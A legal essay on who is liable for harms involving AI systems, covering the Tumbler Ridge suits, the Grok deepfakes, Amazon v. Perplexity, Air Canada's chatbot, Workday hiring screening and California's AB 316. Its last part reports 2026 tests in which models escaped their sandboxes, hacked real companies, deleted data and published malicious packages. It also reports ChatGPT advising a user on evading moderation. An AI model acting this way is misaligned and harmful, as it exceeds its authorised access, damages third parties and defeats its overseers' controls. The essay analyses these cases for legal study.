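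The victims accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their claim that the company's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and wanted to call the police, but the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this and says that Chris Lehane, who runs that department, took no part in the decision and that political and publicity concerns did not affect it.

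OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada. American courts can decline a case that a foreign court is much better placed to hear, and OpenAI says the witnesses and records are in British Columbia. In one motion, quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, it says that the shooting also raises questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) adds that a California court cannot subpoena much of the evidence about causation. The argument is reasonable, but it is awkward for OpenAI that the province whose interests it invokes has chosen to sue in California. OpenAI also made the decision not to call the police, and the people who know most about that decision work for the company.

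In a further motion, made public on 7 December 2026, OpenAI denies that it had any duty to warn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The victims say that updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent material. OpenAI answers that she complained about the new versions and said she would use another company's AI, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

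Those figures show that the safeguards often worked, but not what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT told her how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. The number of refusals could even help the victims, who can ask how many forbidden requests one person must make before someone reviews the account again.

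### The duty to warn

OpenAI's motion compares the company's position with a psychotherapist's because of a Californian case. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he meant to kill a woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police held the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist's relationship with the patient was enough to create this duty, even though the therapist had never met the victim.

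The California legislature later narrowed the rule to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. The courts had already declined to extend it to threats against the general public. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender said that if the county released him he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. The county released him, and he killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the offender had not said which child.

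*Thompson* is a hard precedent for the Tumbler Ridge families to overcome, unless the chats pointed to the school or to particular people. Another suit against OpenAI fits *Tarasoff* better. A woman suing as Jane Doe says the company deactivated her stalker's account after its systems flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that a human team then reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting and a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". She says OpenAI warned none of them and let him keep using ChatGPT. If she proves this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the victims were not identifiable.

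OpenAI can still argue that it is not a therapist, who has professional training, sees a limited number of patients and takes responsibility for their treatment. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only as accounts. The families can answer that OpenAI employed people to assess threats and that those people had assessed this one. OpenAI had already banned the account, so the families are not asking the court to make the company search for dangerous users.

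But a duty based on the ban could discourage companies from reviewing users' conversations, since a company that never reviewed them would escape the duty, while one that did would risk a lawsuit over each decision. Prodigy was in much the same position before Section 230. A legislature can avoid this problem more easily than a judge. American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they discover, without requiring them to look for it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks companies should have to report violent threats too. A statute could also say how serious and specific a threat must be.

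Privacy is OpenAI's best policy argument, but it mainly supports a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and each year its maker wrongly reports one in 100,000 of them. Police would visit 5,000 innocent people a year, including novelists and people who had confided intrusive thoughts to a chatbot because they were afraid to tell anyone else. OpenAI already scans conversations and says it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk" to others, so it has accepted some loss of privacy.

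Even if OpenAI defeated every duty-to-warn claim, it would still face the claims about what ChatGPT wrote. Under California law, special relationships matter when a defendant failed to control or warn about someone else. When the defendant's own conduct caused the harm, courts start from an ordinary duty of care. Jay Edelson, the families' lead lawyer, alluded to this distinction when he said, "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). A court might also apply British Columbia law, under which *Tarasoff* would not be binding.

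The aiding-and-abetting claim looks weaker than the negligence claim. OpenAI knew far more about this user than Twitter knew about the gunman in *Taamneh*, but it responded by banning her, which is hard to reconcile with wanting her to succeed.

Both motions appeared to be pending in early December. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had just refused to keep the conversations entirely secret (see also The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). She allowed narrow redactions, such as of instructions for making weapons, and left the treatment of the complete logs, which are the main evidence for both sides, for a later motion.

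### Grok and the user's request

Elon Musk has put the tool defence more simply than OpenAI's lawyers. In January 2026, after Grok had posted many sexualised pictures of real people on X, he wrote that the chatbot makes images "only according to user requests" and refuses to produce anything illegal.

X users could tag Grok under someone's photograph with a request such as "Remove her clothes", and Grok would post the edited image publicly. xAI, which makes Grok, opened this feature to all users in December 2025. According to one complaint, summarised in ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?*, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which between 41% and 65% were sexualised. xAI restricted the feature on 8 January.

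Four people are suing xAI in a proposed class action in San José, California. Three had posted ordinary photographs on X and found altered versions within days. The fourth says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child. Nobody shared those images on X, so her case does not involve hosting. Plaintiffs in the litigation over Grok allege design and manufacturing defects and negligence, saying xAI left out standard safety measures. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, has sued separately in New York and calls Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed".

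So far xAI has argued mostly about procedure. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, the company wants to move the class action to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The plaintiffs deny that they agreed to those terms. What the plaintiffs have said so far gives the court little reason to decide whether a user's request excuses the company.

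The "only a tool" defence is a poor excuse in principle. A photographic studio that doctors a picture of a customer's neighbour has made the picture, even if the customer asked for it and paid. The request makes the customer responsible too. Musk's statement that Grok refuses illegal requests weakens xAI's position, because it means that Grok, unlike a camera, sorts requests into those it will carry out and those it won't. The reply that people could get the same thing elsewhere also fails here, since the image of this particular woman did not exist until Grok made it.

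### What a rifle or a video recorder cannot do

Unlike a rifle, a chatbot receives a description of what its user wants before it acts, and it composes a new answer each time on computers that its maker controls. *Sony* protected a company whose contact with its customers ended at the sale. If a customer had written to Sony for help with each recording and Sony had replied, the case would have concerned those replies as well as the video recorder it sold.

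The maker can also have the chatbot refuse, so a plaintiff may not need to invent a safer design. She can point to a request that the chatbot refused and ask why it answered a similar one. This comparison can be unfair, because chatbots refuse by recognising patterns and a user can often rephrase a question until it looks harmless. A chatbot strict enough to prevent every dangerous answer would also refuse to answer nurses asking about overdoses and parents worried about a child. Courts can weigh these drawbacks under the risk-utility test.

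A stored conversation that nobody has read is weak evidence of what the company knew. A flag from the company's own software is better evidence, and a review by its staff is better still. OpenAI's position is therefore stronger in the Florida case than in the Tumbler Ridge case, unless the files show that its systems flagged the Florida conversations too.

Updates weaken the argument that the product worked as designed, since the maker keeps choosing the design. Plaintiffs can blame a particular change, as the Raines and the Tumbler Ridge families do. But American courts generally do not let a jury treat a safety improvement made after the harm as proof of earlier fault, because that would discourage such improvements. A plaintiff can sometimes use the improvement to show that a fix was possible.

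Most people use chatbots lawfully. After *Cox* that would nearly decide a copyright case, but it carries less weight in a claim for negligence or defective design. Autopilot's design could be defective even though most people used it without hitting anyone. The user's final choice matters more, particularly when the user chose to commit murder. Goldberg and Zipursky find that judges are reluctant to hold a supplier liable for someone else's crime, and OpenAI can rely on that reluctance. But it lacks the gun industry's strongest protection, because no statute declares a criminal user to be the sole cause of harm done with a chatbot.

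### State suits and a European ban

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses OpenAI and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, without warning that it could be dangerous. Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating the company over the Florida State shooting.

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that month that they too accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. In their complaints, they allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped users with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

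The tool defence does not fit these suits well, because a state that challenges a company's advertising is suing over the company's own words, as the Sandy Hook families did. Consumer protection laws often allow penalties without proof that a statement led to a particular death, so the states may avoid the hardest question in the private suits. They must still prove that the statements were misleading. OpenAI can point to the warnings in its terms, and the states can question whether many children read them.

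The European Union has gone further by banning certain products. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, and AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Laws against sharing intimate images without consent punish what a user does. A ban on apps that undress people in photographs lets a regulator act against the supplier before anyone has used the app on a victim, and it is no defence for the supplier to say that users choose the photographs. Such a ban is easiest to justify when a product has hardly any lawful use, which is also when it would count as tailored to infringement under American copyright law. A general image generator is harder to classify. Grok can undress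 someone in a photograph, but it can also make harmless edits, such as putting a hat on a dog, so a regulator would have to look at what xAI did to prevent the harmful use.

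## When an AI agent acts for someone, whose act is it?

Grok makes pictures on request, but an AI agent can also log in to a user's account at a shop, fill a basket and pay. Before a court can decide whether any of that was wrongful, it has to decide who did it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered this question for a shopping agent. It called the agent a tool, and the company that made it won. Businesses that use AI agents themselves usually lose by similar reasoning, because the law treats what a tool does as the act of whoever uses it.

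### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet. It runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a cheap kettle on Amazon. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the system works like this:

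1. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, and the browser contacts Amazon again if it needs another page.

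Amazon based its case against Perplexity on the fact that Perplexity's computers choose the clicks, some of which happen inside a password-protected account. In its defence, Perplexity relied on the fact that its computers never contact Amazon's.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not want Perplexity's AI products in its store. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) says the companies mainly disagreed about the "user-agent string", a line of text that could have shown Amazon when an AI agent was at work. Perplexity chose not to send one. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon found another way to recognise Comet and blocked it, and that Perplexity then released an update that got round the block. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of using Comet to "covertly intrude"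 into the store. Amazon sued a few days later, in November.

Amazon could be acting both to protect its customers' accounts, as it says, and to suppress a competitor that lets shoppers avoid its advertisements, as Perplexity says.

### The March injunction

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and under a similar California statute. The CFAA is a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or exceeded its authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

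On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power, a rival social network, had used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission, and the Ninth Circuit held that it also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook had told it to stop. Chesney found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 on its response, including staff time on tools to detect and block Comet.

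According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems or opening Amazon accounts for the agents, and required it to destroy the data they had collected there. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it while Perplexity appealed.

Chesney followed *Power Ventures* closely, and critics think that case is the source of the problem. According to *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, courts have almost always found a CFAA violation when a service logs in to an account after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, however useful the service is. This means a website can make a customer's choice of software a possible federal offence by sending the software's maker such a letter.

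### "A tool, not a person"

Three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. Chesney's order had started with authorization, but Judge Milan Smith's opinion starts with whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, because authorization matters only if it had. The Supreme Court had said in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or part of one.

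Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, so Perplexity's servers had not entered them. The judges then asked whether Perplexity had entered them by using the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and that word covers people and companies. Smith wrote that the Assistant is neither and that, however advanced, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, but these activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering.

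The phrase about tools does not decide the case, though it has attracted most of the attention. A hacker's program is also a tool, and the hacker is still the one who broke in. Calling the Assistant a tool shows that it cannot be the person who gained access, but not whether the shopper or Perplexity was using it. The judges settled that question mainly by looking at which computers exchanged messages.

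They dealt with the earlier cases in the same way. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that in *Power Ventures*, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The court in that case had also assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge had found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers by collecting data that Meta had already sent to users. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the Assistant does more than that. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a shopper's address at the checkout, but Safari does not choose which product to buy.

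Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon was a crime, a shopper who requested it might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. Congress probably did not want that when it passed a law against hackers in 1986, and this seems a better reason for the result than the route the messages took.

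The California claim failed for the same reason, which is less convincing here. That statute defines access to include "causing input to" a computer, and it also covers someone who causes a computer to be accessed. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause input to Amazon's computers, even if a browser on the user's device delivers it. The judges answered that the statute still requires a person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

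The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not find customers the best product or price. The judges thought shoppers would blame the Assistant for that, since they had chosen to use it.

### What the ruling leaves open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they did not consider whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had proved its losses. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote, and he expressly left open claims in tort. Amazon could also try other state-law claims, such as interference with its contracts or trespass to chattels, which here means meddling with its servers. The ruling does not affect trademark or other intellectual property claims.

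According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can be effective, and the law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not break the CFAA, but a trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

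Amazon's difficulty is that its customers agreed to its terms and then sent in an AI agent. The IAPP article argues that they, not Perplexity, are in breach. Amazon's terms let it close their accounts, though doing so could lose it sales. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, finds nothing in the record to suggest that it has closed any.

The judges did not decide what would happen if a developer controlled its agent more closely. Wu notes that ChatGPT's agent, as introduced in 2025, works on its own virtual computer, so a machine on OpenAI's side, rather than the user's, contacts the shop. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, that might make OpenAI the party that gained access, even though a shopper would hardly notice the difference. The ruling also offers little guidance on agents that enter systems nobody asked them to enter, as several companies' models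 did during tests in 2026.

### Paper towels and errands

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven Ninth Circuit judges. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon's petition gives the example of a user who says only "order paper towels". Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, presents the user's stored password and clicks through to the checkout. Amazon argues that the user never decided to visit its site, so Perplexity "made all the decisions and took all the actions".

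This is a good objection to the idea that the user always does the accessing, but it does not apply to a user who names the shop. Even the paper-towel user wanted to buy from some shop and let the software choose which. Amazon also complained that the judges had applied the wrong standard of review, and warned against letting their ruling "occupy the field" where there is so little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case is now back with the trial court.

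Other critics like the result but not the reasoning. Wu thinks a rule based on where the software runs cannot last, because AI companies are moving their agents onto their own servers. He would ask whose task the agent was doing. If it buys the kettle its user asked for, it should have the user's right to be on Amazon's site, wherever it runs. If the company uses the same session to copy Amazon's prices for a product of its own, it is no longer acting for the user and should itself answer for the entry. English judges made a similar distinction in 1834 for a servant who takes his master's cart "on a frolic of his own".

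Before the ruling, the law professor Orin Kerr had proposed something similar in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026). He argues that a person who borrows a password is authorized only while acting as the account holder's agent. He compares this to an employee whose boss lends him a house key to feed the pets. The employee may enter to feed them, but he may not search the desk.

The errand test fits how people think about delegation better than the Ninth Circuit's test does, but it is harder for a website to apply, because Amazon can see what the Assistant does in the store but not what the user asked for. Wu accepts this and says evidence of the user's request could come out during a lawsuit. His rule would not help a shop that wants to keep out all AI agents, even if the shop had clearly objected to them.

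EFF, which had filed a brief in support of Perplexity, welcomed the decision because users operate the browser. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called Chesney's order "shockingly poor", was also pleased. But he notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman worries that a software company will become the responsible party once it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" in helping its users. He also asks where the ruling leaves users, since Amazon might now have claims against them.

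### When the business is the user

The same reasoning usually works against a business that uses a machine. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver let his car insurance lapse, had an accident and then paid his premium. The insurer's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm had been told about the accident but said the reinstatement was a computer error. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault" and held the company to the policy.

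The judges in *Bockhorst* reasoned that a computer acts only on the information and directions its programmers give it. The Singapore court made a similar assumption in *Quoine v B2C2*. That was true of an insurer's computer around 1970, but it describes a language model poorly. The result in *Bockhorst* does not depend on this reasoning, because State Farm had chosen to process its policies by machine and sent the notice in its own name.

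American legislatures later wrote this approach into contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Two of these programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it. In their official comment, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it and hold that person generally responsible for the results. They also expected that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

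The word "agent" is slightly misleading here. In ordinary law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal, and owes that principal duties. A program cannot owe duties, so the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Wu quotes, describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". This can leave the user of a program worse off than someone who employs a human. If a purchasing clerk orders something he had no authority to buy, and the seller had no reason to think he had that authority, his employer can often refuse to pay. If a program placed the order, it would be harder for its user to argue that it had exceeded its authority, because the program is treated as a tool.

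If a furniture retailer's AI purchasing agent orders a thousand unwanted chairs and the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake, the retailer has probably bought them. The uniform act lets a person undo some errors, such as typing 100 instead of 10 into a website that gives no chance to correct the number. But that rule protects only a human who makes an error when dealing with someone else's program. Because the retailer's own program made the error, the retailer would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

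The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed this problem in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can adopt as their own law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other side cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. For example, a seller that receives an order for a thousand chairs from a café with ten tables ought to check before shipping them, though the same order from a hotel chain might raise no suspicion. Because the exception depends on what the other side should have realised, it would still work for an AI system whose behaviour nobody programmed in detail.

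These rules decide who is bound by the contract, but not who ultimately bears the loss. The retailer that has to pay for the chairs might still recover some of the money from the agent's developer if the contract between them allows it.

### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada tried to avoid this result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Its chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days, but the chatbot's message linked to a page that said the airline would not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the discount.

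Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

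The decision binds no other court, and the sum was tiny. Air Canada's losing argument was a version of the autonomy defence, and it would have failed even if a human clerk at the airport had given Moffatt the same wrong answer.

The case also shows that the person typing into a tool is not always its user. Moffatt typed the questions, but Air Canada was using the chatbot to deal with its customers. If Perplexity's Comet browser had misread a correct page on the airline's website and given Moffatt the same wrong advice, he would have been the user. Air Canada would have said nothing false, and he would have had to consider a claim against Perplexity instead.

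### When the vendor does the work

All these cases dealt only with the user's liability. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main American case in which a judge considered whether the company that supplied the software could be liable.

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and that every employer turned him down. He received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, in a federal court in California for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

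Federal discrimination laws mostly bind employers, but they define an employer to include its agents. Workday used the tool defence, arguing that it supplied software and its customers decided whom to hire. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint, but in July 2024 she let a revised version continue. She reasoned that, if his allegations were true, employers had given Workday the traditional recruiter's job of rejecting some applicants and sending others forward, and that a company doing that job for an employer can be its agent.

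Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet. An employer can use one to sort applicants by exam score and discard the bottom half, but the employer has chosen the test and the program only sorts, so the spreadsheet's maker has taken over none of the decision. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, recommended some applicants and rejected others, rather than just applying an employer's criteria in a "rote way". A human screening firm that did this would be an agent, and Lin thought treating software differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

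Her reading also closes a gap in liability. Suppose a vendor secretly designed its program to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer unaware of this would not have discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor could escape liability by saying that it only made a tool, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. Holding the vendor liable does not excuse the employer, which can still be liable for using a screening method with discriminatory effects.

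Lin rejected one of Mobley's theories, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds workers for employers. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action. People aged 40 and over can join if they applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and its system did not recommend them. Workday had said that its customers' software turned down 1.1 billion applications in that period, so the group could be very large. In July 2025 she included applicants screened with HiredScore, an AI product Workday had bought the year before.

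The case continued in 2026, and no court appears to have decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that it did and says its customers keep control of hiring. An appeals court could end much of the age claim on a separate ground. The federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot sue under the federal age law over a practice that unintentionally disadvantages older people.

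*Mobley* and *Perplexity* seem to conflict, since Perplexity's servers also make choices that a customer has delegated. The difference is mostly in the statutes. The discrimination laws expressly cover an employer's agents, and judges read them broadly to protect workers. The CFAA covers whoever "accesses" a computer, and judges read it narrowly because people can go to prison for violating it. Amazon's complaint that Perplexity "made all the decisions" would be much more useful under a law like the discrimination statutes. Lin also avoided deciding whether software can be a person, because the agent in her case was Workday itself.

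Her distinction will be harder to apply to a general-purpose model. If an employer pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, the chatbot exercises judgement in a way that no spreadsheet does. But the chatbot's developer did not build it for hiring, has not agreed to screen anyone for the employer, and may not know about this use. The developer would have a better claim than Workday that it supplied only a tool. If the same developer sold a recruiting agent that read the CVs and sent out the rejections, its position would be much closer to Workday's.

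## What if nobody told the agent to do it?

An employer that buys a recruiting agent at least wants it to reject some applicants. But between July and September 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests without being asked to. The tool defence depends on a user having chosen the harm. In these tests the user was the developer, acting directly or through a testing company it had hired, so calling the model a tool would only put the blame back on the developer.

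### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but they escaped and looked for the answers to the test. The company called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a longer account published in August, adds that the models obtained some private data, and treats the episode as evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

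Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during exercises set up by Irregular, an outside testing company. In September it added a fourth incident, from January. In each exercise, the model was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

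Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August, which a spokesperson blamed on "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Google said the model stopped once it had worked out that the companies were real, and did no damage (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Google also said this was not misalignment, the usual term for a model acting against its developer's aims.

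A company's explanation of an incident could matter in court. A victim would examine how the company and Irregular ran the test if the problem was an open internet connection, or how the company trained the model if the problem was the model. Anthropic has moved from the first explanation towards the second, and a victim's lawyer would certainly quote its candid later conclusion. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that its models tended to misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were recklessly willing to do harm to finish a task.

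An open connection can't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

### Why criminal law fits badly

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the judges held that an AI agent cannot be the intruder under the CFAA, the federal law against hacking. The intruder must be someone else, and in the 2026 tests the obvious candidate is the company that was running the model. But the CFAA's main offences require that a person entered a computer knowingly or intentionally.

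In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies meant to break in. Even if an agent does something intentionally, he said, it will be hard to attribute that intention to the company.

The companies did tell their models to break into something, but they meant a fictional target. Suppose a shop owner hires a locksmith to test the locks at 12 Elm Street, and the locksmith breaks into 12 Elm Road by mistake. He meant to force a lock, but he thought he had the owner's permission. He will have to pay for the damage, but he is probably not guilty of burglary.

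Michael Zweiback, who used to lead the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, was more open to the idea of a prosecution. He said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and that prosecutors would have to consider making an example of the company if an agent caused substantial damage. The CFAA does cover reckless damage, but only by someone who entered the computer intentionally, so a prosecutor using that provision would still face Raj's objection.

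The objection would be much weaker if a company learned that its model was inside somebody else's system and let it continue. None of the four companies has reported doing that. OpenAI's account comes closest to showing advance knowledge, although it describes knowledge of internet access rather than of attacks. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how much this mattered, and the tests resumed.

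At a congressional hearing in September, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. He added that "we can't be punishing people if they created something lawfully" and a criminal then altered it and passed it on. Patel was in effect applying the tool defence to criminal law. That position is reasonable when a criminal has altered the model, but it does not fit the break-ins, which involved no criminal.

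Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they too must prove a violation, and they cannot use the Act to sue over the negligent design of software. Ordinary tort law would usually serve them better. Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, wants companies held accountable for mistakes like these but said his company would not take legal action for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on any of the incidents.

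### What California's AB 316 removes and what it keeps

A company sued in tort might be tempted to argue that the AI system acted by itself. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids this autonomy defence in civil cases. The law is a single short section of the state's Civil Code:

- **Subsection (a)** defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. Chatbots and shopping agents easily fit this definition.
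- **Subsection (b)** applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. That covers the developer, a firm that adapts someone else's model, and the deployer. It apparently also covers a private person who sends an agent shopping. None of them may argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm".
- **Subsection (c)(1)** keeps every other affirmative defence, and expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability.
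- **Subsection (c)(2)** lets a defendant show that another person or entity was partly at fault.

Legislators were trying to block the autonomy defence before it succeeded. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with the defence and cited Air Canada's failed attempt to use it over its chatbot. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system's behaviour, even evidence relevant to causation or to someone else's fault. The committee answered that defendants could still present such relevant evidence and that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their claims. Subsection (c) of the statute now says much the same.

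The banned argument differs little from the permitted ones. A developer may not argue that its agent acted on its own, but it may argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the agent did, and it will use much of the same evidence. The permitted argument fails if the *kind* of behaviour was foreseeable, and since the summer of 2026 no large developer can plausibly claim that break-ins during hacking tests are unforeseeable.

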